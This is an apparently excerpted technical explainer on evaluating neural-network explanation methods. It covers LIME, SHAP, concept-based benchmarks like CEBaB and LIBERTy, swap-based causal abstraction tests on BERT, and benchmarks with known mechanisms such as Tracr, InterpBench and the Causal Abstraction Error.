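Attention is one place where large errors can arise. An attention weight determines how much information a head takes from each word. When a weight is close to zero, small changes in the underlying score barely affect it, and Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that it becomes large only after a substantial change. For example, if a head divides its attention between two words and one has a weight of 0.01, raising that word's score by 5 increases its weight to 0.60, while a linear estimate from the gradient gives only 0.06.

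Gradient estimates can also fail for a whole model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.089). For changes to directions in the instructions, the estimated effect was positive and the largest of any type of change, but the real effect was negative. It is worth checking a sample of real swaps in each new model before relying on the estimates.

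A method can also be useful without following the network's true gradient. Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which treats attention weights and some other nonlinear parts of the network as constants when it calculates gradients. They used RelP's scores to select units in Llama 3.1 8B that help it choose between singular and plural verbs, then set all the other units of the same type to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP selected better units than integrated gradients in almost every comparison, and needed one gradient calculation instead of 10. The evidence that these units matter comes from intervening on the original network, so it doesn't depend on whether RelP's approximations are accurate.

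### LIME tests only inputs and outputs

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues express its fidelity as

(1/n) × the sum of distance(L(x′), H(x′)) over n nearby inputs x′,

where L(x′) is the network's output and H(x′) is the simple model's output. A smaller value means a closer match.

This is a form of approximate abstraction. Each intervention sets the input to one of the nearby examples, and the score is the unweighted average distance between the two models' outputs. The test treats each model as having only two variables, an input and an output. Even if the simple model is a decision tree with several steps, the test doesn't compare those steps with anything inside the network.

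As a result, two networks that always give the same outputs get the same explanation, provided that LIME uses the same nearby inputs. For example, the two three-digit adding networks from earlier output h1 + h3 and h2 respectively. To explain the output for (1, 2, 3), LIME can replace any of the digits with zeros, which gives eight versions of the input. For both networks, a sum that gives the presence of each digit a weight of 1, 2 and 3 respectively fits all eight outputs exactly. The explanations are identical and have perfect fidelity, even though the earlier swap of h1 changed only the first network's output.

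This is not a fault if the question is only about behaviour. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. If two networks make the same decision for every application, the answer should be the same for both. LIME's supporters consider it an advantage that it works with any model without access to the model's activations. But it would be a mistake to treat LIME's simple model as a description of the network's internal steps.

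### What SHAP adds

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because the change can depend on which features are already present, SHAP averages over every possible order:

score of feature i = average over all orders of (output with i and the features before it − output with only the features before it).

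Values from a set of background examples replace the missing features. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the background examples, a property much like the completeness axiom. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n features, so software usually has to approximate the average for large networks.

SHAP therefore has a precise rule for sharing credit when features interact. Take a network that computes "x1 and x2", with zeros standing in for missing inputs and both real inputs equal to 1. Adding x1 first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second raises the output to 1, so its score is the average, 0.5. By symmetry, x2 also scores 0.5. A weighted sum fitted equally to all four input combinations would predict 0.75 for the real input, while the SHAP scores add up to the correct output, 1.

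The averaging also hides whether both inputs are necessary or either is sufficient. For "x1 or x2", adding x1 first raises the output to 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so both inputs again score 0.5. Changing x1 to 0 distinguishes the two cases, since "and" becomes False and "or" stays True.

SHAP has the same limitation as LIME when researchers apply it to a network's inputs, because the scores depend only on the network's behaviour. Researchers can also treat internal activations as the features, but they then need to be clear about which function's output SHAP is explaining.

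### SHAP scores compared with interventions on GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. They used GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews.

They trained two probes to predict from these features whether a review was positive. The linear probe was right 76.1% of the time and the MLP probe 73.5%. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions.

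To check the scores, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They then compared the rankings using two correlations. The correlation for size ignores the signs and shows whether features with larger scores had larger effects. The correlation for direction shows whether the signed scores predicted which word the change would favour. The table covers 116 features that were active reasonably often and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

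| Scores from | Correlation for size | Correlation for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP probe: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP probe: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP probe: simpler gradient method | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the interventions. For the MLP probe, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. For the linear probe, they must agree perfectly, because all three multiply the feature's weight by the difference between its activation and its average in the background examples. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them has identified what the network uses.

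The study is weaker evidence against SHAP, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions tested GPT-2. The linear probe's SHAP scores are exactly right about the probe, but they will still fail this test if the probe relies on a feature that GPT-2 ignores. The correlations may be low largely because a probe can decode a concept that GPT-2 doesn't use.

Averaging causes a more specific problem for the results on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 test sentences, with 100 training sentences as the background. For the linear probe, this average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activations in the two sets. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is close to random. We should therefore expect a correlation near zero even if the score for every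 sentence were correct. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, which may be why they predicted direction better.

Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging, but they also correlated weakly with the effects. Among features active in a given sentence, the linear probe's SHAP scores had an average correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effects and 0.14 with their direction. For the MLP probe, the figures were 0.08 and 0.09.

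In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences in ways that had a known effect on sentiment, either deleting the only emotional word or adding a phrase such as "it was wonderful". GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. SHAP scores for individual sentences identified the features that changed reasonably well after an addition (0.792, where chance is 0.5), but were close to chance after a deletion (0.520). Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the scores describe the edited sentence, where features that responded to the deleted word may no longer be active.

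The number of features tested matters too. The linear probe's SHAP scores had a correlation of −0.083 with the size of the effects in one random sample of 20 features, but the average correlation over 10 such samples was 0.264. The study covers only one small model, one layer and one task, so it can't establish how well SHAP works on internal features in general.

### Restaurant reviews and a simple baseline

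People often want explanations in terms of concepts rather than individual words or units. For example, they may want to know how much food quality affected a predicted restaurant rating. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created the *CEBaB* dataset to test such explanations. They asked people to edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. In one simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" when the food changes from good to bad. The dataset contains 15,089 texts.

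The researcher runs a rating model on the original and the edited review, and the difference between the outputs is the effect of the edit. An explanation method has to predict this effect without access to the edited review. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and measured effects. Geiger and colleagues describe this in terms of causal abstraction, with a high-level model that has only two variables, the quality of the food and the network's output. CEBaB therefore tests explanations of behaviour, even when the methods use internal activations.

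Abraham and colleagues compared several methods with a simple baseline. To predict the effect of bad food, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same values for the other three aspects, then compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. Most of the methods failed to beat this baseline, including INLP (the erasure method), ConceptSHAP (which uses SHAP's rule to divide credit among concepts), and TCAV (which measures how the output responds to a small movement along a concept's direction in the representation).

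TCAV and ConceptSHAP were at a disadvantage because the versions in the comparison give one result for each concept and review, regardless of the concept's new value. They therefore predict the same effect whether the food changes from good to bad or the edited review doesn't mention it. A poor result on CEBaB shows that their scores don't accurately predict these effects, but the scores might still rank concepts usefully.

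Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, took a different approach, training a second network to predict what the first would do after an edit. This proxy learns to copy the original network's outputs on ordinary reviews and also on edited versions that it doesn't receive. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of telling the proxy about the edit:

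- **An extra token:** the proxy receives the original review with a token that stands for the change, such as "food becomes negative".
- **A swap:** the proxy receives the original review, and part of its representation comes from another review in which the food is bad. Training pushes the proxy to store everything relevant about food in that part.

Both versions achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time. They needed examples of edited reviews for training, but these could be human edits or other reviews with the right combination of aspects. The proxies also predicted ratings about as well as the original network.

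Even a good proxy is evidence only about the original network's behaviour. Training gave the swap version a part that represents food, but the original may store the same information in a completely different way. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original network, so that the explanation describes the internal workings of the network in use.

### Newer tests with generated texts

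CEBaB has short reviews, only four concepts, and human edits that may change more than the intended aspect. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) addresses these limits by generating texts from an explicit causal model. Its three datasets contain job applicants' personal statements, descriptions of medical symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence. Each dataset has at least eight concepts.

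Toker and colleagues use the causal model to set a value for every concept, then have GPT-4o write a passage that expresses those values. To create the edited version, they change one concept, recalculate any others that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the passage again with the same narrative template and background details. In the job dataset, for example, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. The measured effect of gender includes these indirect effects, while CEBaB's edits were supposed to keep everything else the same.

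The table gives average results for explanations of individual predictions. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with the right concepts, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
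| Ask a language model to write the edited text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept with LEACE (medical texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching methods did better than language models' edits here, although they had done worse on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating CEBaB's human edits, which is different from predicting how a change would affect the other concepts. The best method's lead may also depend on the network being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small network trained on the same task as the network used for matching, but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

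Toker and colleagues also tested ConceptSHAP's ranking of concepts across a whole dataset. In each of the two examples they report in detail, only one of its top three concepts was among the three with the largest measured effects. The best matching method identified two of those three in one example and all three in the other.

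## A worked case: probes, integrated gradients and swaps on one language inference model

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied probes, integrated gradients and swaps to the same network, a version of BERT trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces swaps to a 2020 study of how networks handle word meaning and negation. The 2021 study used a harder task, where the answer depends on several steps of logic, to test whether BERT goes through those steps.

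### The task

In natural language inference, a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The study's dataset, MQNLI, comes from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). A program generates its sentences from a template with slots for a subject, a verb and an object. The subject and object each have a quantifier ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), an optional adjective and a noun. The verb can have an adverb and a negation. A padding token fills each empty slot, so every position in the premise has a counterpart in the hypothesis.

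Here is one pair:

- **Premise:** every tall kid happily kicks every rock
- **Hypothesis:** no tall kid does not kick some large rock

The hypothesis means, in a roundabout way, that every tall kid kicks some large rock. The premise entails this under the dataset's assumption that large rocks exist.

The vocabulary is easy by design. Two different nouns in matching positions always count as unrelated, and so do two different verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negation and modifiers combine.

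### The tree behind the labels

Natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with phrases, can solve these problems. It finds the relations between matching words, then uses them to find the relations between larger and larger phrases. The seven possible relations include equivalence ("couch" and "sofa"), entailment ("crow" and "bird"), reverse entailment ("bird" and "crow"), independence ("hungry" and "hippo") and alternation ("cat" and "dog"), which means that nothing can be both but some things are neither.

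| Part of the sentence | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun phrase | tall kid | tall kid | equivalence |
| Verb and adverb | happily kicks | kicks | entailment |
| Object noun phrase | rock | large rock | reverse entailment |
| Verb and object | happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | entailment |
| Verb and object, with negation | happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | alternation |
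| Whole sentence | every tall kid… | no tall kid… | entailment |

These steps form a tree-shaped causal model with 14 intermediate variables. Five are for the phrases in the table, six are for pairs of single words, two are for pairs of quantifiers, and one is for the pair of negation slots. Once the model has computed that "rock" and "large rock" stand in reverse entailment, the rest of the calculation uses only that relation, not the words.

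### Training and accuracy

Geiger and colleagues used the hardest train-test split of the data. The training set covers every possible input to each step of the tree, but includes only what a simple symbolic learner would need to solve the test set. That learner also needs the correct relation for each phrase, so each of the 500,000 training examples came with 11 smaller ones, such as "rock" and "large rock" with the label "reverse entailment".

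| Network | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 46.32 |
| Average of the word vectors | 53.99 |
| CompTreeNN, with the tree built in | 80.21 |
| CompTreeNTN, a stronger version | 90.32 |
| BERT | 88.50 |
| BERT without pretraining | about 49.1 |
| BERT without the phrase examples | 54.51 |

Guessing would score about 33%. The BiLSTM, an older network that reads text word by word in both directions, got 99.42% of its training examples right, so it had mostly memorised them. BERT was the first general-purpose network to do well on this test. The only earlier networks to score above 54% had the tree built into their design, so it was natural to ask whether BERT had learned something like the tree.

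### Testing one variable at a time

Geiger and colleagues tested each variable separately:

1. Simplify the tree to a high-level model with one intermediate variable. For the object noun phrase, this model finds the relation from the two adjectives and two nouns, then finds the answer from that relation and the remaining words.
2. List candidate locations. For this variable, they are the representations at the four words and at BERT's marker tokens, in each of the first 11 layers.
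3. Choose 1,000 examples that the network classifies correctly, and perform a swap for every ordered pair. This takes a million swaps at each location.
4. Link two examples if the swaps between them succeed in both directions.
5. Find the largest clique, a set of examples that are all linked to one another. It must include at least one impactful pair, where the high-level model predicts a new answer.
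6. Report the location with the largest clique.

In one swap, the base is the kicking example, and the source has the premise "every silly professor sells not every book" and the same sentence with "chair" in place of "book" as its hypothesis. "Book" and "chair" are independent, so the swap changes the base's object relation from reverse entailment to independence. The high-level model's answer then changes from entailment to neutral, as it would if the base's hypothesis were about a chair instead of a large rock. The swap succeeds if BERT's answer also becomes neutral.

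Within a clique, every swap agrees, so the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network for those examples.

The table gives the size of the largest clique as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

| Variable | BERT (%) | BiLSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjective | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Subject quantifier | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Verb and object, with negation | 11.8 | 0.9 |
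| Verb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Verb and adverb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Object noun | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Adverb | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Object quantifier | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Subject noun phrase | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Subject adjective | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Subject noun | 5.5 | 1.2 |

BERT has the larger clique for every variable. Both networks were tested only on examples they got right, so BERT's higher accuracy can't by itself explain the gap. But the search favoured BERT somewhat, because only BERT's candidate locations included the marker tokens.

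The best result was for the object noun phrase, at the position of the premise's object adjective in BERT's fourth layer. In the kicking example, that position holds only a padding token, but BERT can still use it because each layer can bring in information from other positions.

### Rival explanations of the same location

A clique of 383 examples is more convincing if similar but wrong models do worse. Geiger and colleagues therefore varied the words that the intermediate variable combines, adding one word or removing one or two. The table shows some of the results.

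| Words combined by the variable | Largest clique (%) |
|---|---|
| Both object adjectives and both object nouns | 38.3 |
| The same, plus the premise's subject noun | 37.2 |
| The same, plus the premise's verb | 35.6 |
| The same, plus the hypothesis's subject noun | 12.0 |
| Without the premise's object noun | 33.8 |
| Without the premise's object adjective | 15.8 |
| Without either object adjective | 8.8 |

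The original model did best, but adding the premise's subject noun reduced the clique by only 11 examples. There is no obvious reason why BERT would combine that noun with the object, and adding the hypothesis's subject noun had a much larger effect. Each model also gets its own clique, which can leave out the examples that the model explains badly. These results are good evidence that the adjectives matter at this location, but they don't clearly single out the original model.

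### What the probes found

Geiger and colleagues also trained linear probes at the same candidate locations to predict the relation between the object noun phrases. They used 12,800 examples from BERT's training set, leaving out any that BERT got wrong. The probes could predict the relation at nearly every location, but swaps had a substantial effect at only a few.

Selectivity, which corrects for what a probe can memorise, didn't change this pattern. The control task gave each distinct pair of noun phrases a random label. There were too many possible pairs for a probe to memorise their labels, so its control accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing among four relations. Selectivity was therefore about 25 points below accuracy everywhere.

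For quantifiers, the same correction removed almost all of the score. Four quantifiers form only 16 possible pairs, each with its own correct label. Both the real task and the control task therefore require learning a label for each of the 16 pairs. A probe can learn either task equally well, so selectivity is close to zero whether or not BERT represents anything useful about quantifiers.

BERT may still use the relation at positions where a swap failed. Each test replaced the representation at only one position, so copies of the relation at other positions could have hidden its role. The probe results are compatible with such copies.

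### What integrated gradients found

For integrated gradients, Geiger and colleagues chose examples in which the premise and hypothesis differ at exactly one position, like the pair with "book" and "chair". They expected that position to matter most because the two sentences are otherwise identical. They compared its score with the score of a randomly chosen position where the words matched.

The differing positions had higher scores, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p < 0.00001. This test checks whether one of two measurements from each example tends to be larger. Such a small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

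This confirms that integrated gradients can pick out an important position. It doesn't show whether the representation there holds the word, its relation to the matching word, or the relation between two whole phrases, since any of these could affect the answer. The comparison with swaps is also uneven, because the scores come from BERT's first layer and the best swap result comes from the fourth. The scores come from the first layer because in later layers they concentrate on the marker token that BERT's classifier reads.

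### How much the result establishes

BERT learned the intermediate relations partly from the extra phrase examples, which taught it to output the relation between object noun phrases when it saw only those phrases. Without these examples, its test accuracy fell from 88.50% to 54.51%. The study therefore can't show that BERT would learn the same steps from whole sentences alone.

The phrase examples don't fully explain the result either. They didn't specify where BERT should store a relation, or require BERT to use it when judging a whole sentence. The BiLSTM had the same extra examples and showed almost no sign of the tree. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues trained networks on MQNLI with interchange intervention training, which rewards correct answers after swaps. These networks matched the high-level model better than networks that learned the intermediate values as additional labels, so training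 a network to produce a value evidently doesn't ensure that the network uses it.

The score of 38.3% also comes from searching for the best location and the largest clique on the same 1,000 examples, with no separate set to confirm the result. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, because if each pair of examples had an independent 90% chance of being linked, the largest clique would contain only about 70 examples.

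But the links aren't independent. The object noun phrases have four possible relations, so at least 250 of the 1,000 examples must share a relation. Those examples would form a clique even in a network that never responded to swaps. Requiring an impactful pair rules out that clique, but one such pair is enough. The BiLSTM's clique of seven examples suggests that the requirement is hard to meet by accident. Still, 38.3% would be easier to interpret alongside the number of impactful pairs in the clique.

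Even if a clique contained many impactful pairs, the location might store only the four words and not the relation itself. In the later DAS experiment on BERT, the directions that behaved like a relation mostly stored the words.

For 617 of the 1,000 examples, the study offers no exact account of how BERT uses the object noun phrases, though some of these examples may have failed only a few swaps. Geiger and colleagues don't identify a property that separates the other 383 examples from the rest, so we can't predict from the result which new sentences the explanation will fit.

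The evidence for the tree as a whole is weaker than for this one variable. The subject and object noun phrases have similar roles in the tree, but their cliques contain 67 and 383 examples. Each variable also has its own best location and clique, and these cliques may share few examples. To show that BERT follows the tree, an experimenter would have to align several variables at once and check that changing a phrase's relation also changes the relation stored for the larger phrase that contains it.

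## Benchmarks in which the right explanation is known

Probes, integrated gradients and swaps gave different explanations of the same BERT network. Nobody could check whether any of them was correct, because nobody knows how BERT classifies the sentences. To evaluate a method, researchers need a system whose mechanism they already know.

Respected methods can do badly on such a test. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience tools to a microprocessor. The tools did not recover the chip's meaningful high-level properties, even though engineers had designed it and every part of it was observable.

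Researchers can build a known mechanism into a neural network by compiling a program directly into its weights, or by training it until it behaves like a chosen causal model under swaps. They can also use other systems whose workings are already known from engineering or physics, such as circuits and simulated gases.

### Compile a program into a network

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. One example program reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Tracr compiles it in six steps:

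1. List the program's operations and how they depend on each other. Here, the program first checks whether each letter is an "x" and then computes the fraction.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Turn each operation into a part of a network. An operation on one position at a time becomes a small multilayer perceptron, and an operation that combines positions becomes an attention head.
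4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the representation, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weights.

The resulting network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the "x" activations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

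A researcher therefore knows what a good method should find. A probe should be able to read the "x" variable after the layer that computes it, but not from a part that holds only the fraction. Changing the variable from 0 to 1 at the second position should change the fractions to 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled networks to test probes, gradient-based attribution and causal interventions.

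The drawback is that compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and variables never share directions. A search over single units can do well on such a network, but success there doesn't show that it would work when variables are spread over many units. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the representation into fewer dimensions. Compiled programs are still used as tests, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, which also covers ways to translate them into networks with more natural weights.

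### Train a network to match a causal model

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which corrected the "and" network, uses swaps as training examples. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the network's output after a swap and the high-level model's. Geiger and colleagues proved that if the mismatch falls to zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

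In the "and" network, the single training step used the failed swap of h1 with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), which had given −0.05 instead of a positive result. The step raised the weights that had contributed to this result, such as the weight from x1 to h1, which went from 0.45 to 0.50. After the step, the same swap gives about 0.13, or True. The unit h1 still depends slightly on x2, but no longer enough to change any answer.

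IIT only swaps the parts of the network aligned with a high-level variable, so unmapped units can still affect the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this in *InterpBench*. For example, suppose the high-level model computes M = 3x and outputs M + 2. A network could have an aligned unit m = 3x and two unmapped units, u = x and v = −x, and output m + u + v + 2. Every swap of m succeeds because u and v cancel out. But if x is 1 and we replace u with its value for x = 4, the output rises from 5 to 8, although the explanation treats u as irrelevant.

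Gupta and colleagues therefore introduced strict IIT, which also swaps unmapped parts during training and penalises any resulting change in the output. They trained networks for 16 tasks with each method, and all the networks reached 100% IIA. Unmapped parts often affected the output in the networks trained with ordinary IIT, but had little effect in those trained with strict IIT.

The InterpBench collection contains 86 of these strictly trained networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 continues sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their weights are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's are. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five methods for finding circuits:

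- ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, was significantly better than every other method except attribution patching with integrated gradients.
- Attribution patching with a single gradient did poorly.
- Two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, did worse than ACDC. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing.

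Gupta and colleagues say integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a modest difference. The ranking may also partly reflect how they trained the networks. Training to perfect agreement left very small gradients, which could disadvantage methods that rely on a single gradient.

InterpBench is also somewhat circular, because its networks count as implementing their circuits on the basis of swap tests, whereas a Tracr network implements its program by construction. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the intended circuits did affect the output. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as unreliable. The networks are also tiny and each does only one task, so success on InterpBench doesn't establish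 that a method will work on a large language model, though failure is a bad sign.

### Ten systems and more than thirty measures

A benchmark can also test the measures that researchers use to judge explanations. To do this, Méloux and colleagues assembled ten systems, each with an accepted high-level explanation, an alignment, and versions in which the explanation or the alignment is deliberately broken. The systems are a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat flow in one and two dimensions, a magnet, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a Tracr transformer.

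The transformer reads three numbers and ranks each by counting how many of the others are smaller. For (4, 1, 5), the ranks are 1, 0 and 2. One broken explanation counts how many are larger, which would give 1, 2 and 0. In the processor, the break is a register bit stuck at zero.

Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures from four families.

| Family | What the explanation has to reproduce | Examples |
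|---|---|---|
| Observational | Outputs on ordinary inputs | Squared error, differences between distributions |
| Functional | How the output responds to changes in the input | Sensitivity indices, agreement between attributions |
| Informational | What the system's internal states contain | Probing accuracy, information bottleneck |
| Causal | The effects of interventions | IIA, Causal Abstraction Error |

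The attribution measure compares how much a small change to each input shifts the system's output and the explanation's output. Méloux and colleagues regard LIME and SHAP as proxies for this kind of agreement, but they did not evaluate explanations from those methods. The probes are linear and predict the explanation's variables.

A good measure should report almost no error for a valid explanation and a clear error for a broken one. Méloux and colleagues set the limits at 0.10 for valid explanations and 0.15 for broken ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, after looking at the full results. Only causal measures reliably separated the two. Several measures from the other families gave high errors even to valid explanations, and many worked on only a few of the systems.

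This is weak evidence about probing neural networks in particular. In several systems, the high-level variables are measurements of the system, such as temperature and pressure, so a probe has nothing hidden to find. The only neural network among the ten systems is a transformer that was compiled with Tracr rather than trained.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that did best was the authors' own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It is the average distance between the two sides of the causal abstraction requirement:

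CAE = average over interventions i of D(τ(L after i), H after ω(i)).

As before, L is the low-level system, H is the high-level model, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. D measures the distance between the results and is zero when they agree. To draw an intervention, the researcher randomly chooses how many variables to set, which ones, and their values. The researcher can make these choices in the low-level system, or make them in the high-level model and then pick a random low-level state that matches.

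With a chosen probability, the test also disturbs the unmapped units by adding random noise to continuous units and picking new random values for true-or-false ones. The high-level model gets no matching change because, under the explanation, those units are irrelevant, so any effect on the output counts as an error.

CAE also measures how far apart the results are, while IIA only records whether the outputs match. CAE can set a variable to any value in its range, whereas a swap uses only values that a real input produces. However, CAE requires a full value map that can be run backwards, from a high-level value to a matching low-level state. Tracr and the simulated systems provide one, but trained language models usually don't.

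The gas simulation shows how CAE can measure the range over which an explanation holds. The ideal gas law has an error of about 0.02 for a thin gas, where particles rarely interact. The error grows as the gas gets denser and is close to 1 above a density of 0.45 in the simulation's units.

### Six broken explanations

Méloux and colleagues also built six small systems whose broken explanations are hard to detect from ordinary behaviour. For each measure, they scored the valid and broken versions over 100 runs and tested whether the scores differed significantly. The third column of the table shows CAE without disturbing the unmapped units.

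| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA detects it | CAE, mapped units only | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource changes the size of the prey population | No | No | Yes |
| An unmapped backup path can change the output (the "XOR leak") | No | No | Yes |
| An intermediate variable is 3x instead of 2x, and a later step compensates | No | Yes | Yes |
| The output supposedly depends on an intermediate variable that it ignores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
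| A rule is wrong only for a value that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The output supposedly ignores an intermediate variable that it depends on | No | Yes | Yes |

No measure from the other three families succeeded consistently, and the fourth case shows why. The system computes m = 2x + 1 and, without using m, y = 3x + 2. The broken explanation claims that y = 1.5m + 0.5, which also equals 3x + 2. The system and the explanation therefore give the same output for every x, and their outputs respond identically to changes in x. A probe can also read m perfectly, as it could in the adding network that ignores h1.

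The XOR leak takes a few more steps to follow. The high-level model copies the input X to M and then M to the output Y, where each variable is 0 or 1. The real system has two extra units, a and b, which the alignment leaves unmapped, and its output is

y = m or (a xor b),

where "a xor b" is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1.

1. In normal operation, a and b are both 0, so "a xor b" is 0 and y equals m. The explanation is right about every ordinary input.
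2. Take a base input of 0 and a source input of 1. Swapping m changes it from 0 to 1, and y changes to 1 as well. The high-level model predicts the same, so the swap succeeds, as does every other swap of m.
3. Now leave m at 0 and set a to 1. "a xor b" becomes 1, and so does y. The high-level model still gives 0, so there is an error.
4. Set b to 1 as well. "a xor b" returns to 0, and the error disappears.

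The test has to change a and b independently while m is 0. If it gives them random values, they differ half the time, so repeated sampling soon reveals the leak. Swapping in values of a and b from real inputs would not reveal it, because both are always 0 on those inputs.

The leak makes the explanation wrong as an account of everything the system could do, but the explanation still correctly describes everything the system does in normal operation. This distinction matters when applying CAE to trained networks, because an explanation of a language model usually leaves most units unmapped. Adding random noise to all of those units could disrupt the output even if the explanation describes normal behaviour well.

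The case with 3x and 2x also depends on how the values of the two variables are matched. The system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, while the explanation has M = 3x and outputs (2/3)M + 3. If equal numbers must match, the explanation fails, because setting both variables to 6 gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. But with a value map that translates m = 4 into M = 6, both outputs are 7, and the explanation is a perfect abstraction in different units. It passes under IIA because a swap copies the activation regardless of what number it represents. It is debatable whether that is a failure.

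Two of the reported results for IIA don't fit its standard definition. A swap never inserts an unreachable value, so IIA shouldn't detect a rule that is wrong only for unreachable values. But it should detect the last case in the table, where the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. With a base of 1 and a source of 3, swapping m gives 11 in the system and 5 in the explanation. The discrepancy may come from the benchmark's choice of swaps. Standard swaps would still detect only two of the six cases, but one of the two would be different.

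The six cases are good evidence that a wrong explanation can have perfect IIA, because anyone can check the arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that CAE is the best general measure, because the same researchers designed the measure and the cases, and two of the cases require disturbing unmapped units. Most of the ten larger systems have no unmapped units, so that part of the test has no effect in those systems.

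### How many interventions it takes

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the valid explanation from the broken one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. Disturbing unmapped units sometimes slowed detection. In the case with the unreachable value, it also occasionally caused errors in the valid version, which narrowed the gap between the scores.

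Thirty tries are enough only for errors that are fairly common. If an error appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of missing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3/p tries, which is around 30 for an error on 10% of inputs and 300 for an error on 1%. With 30 tries, an error on 1% of inputs would go unnoticed 74% of the time.

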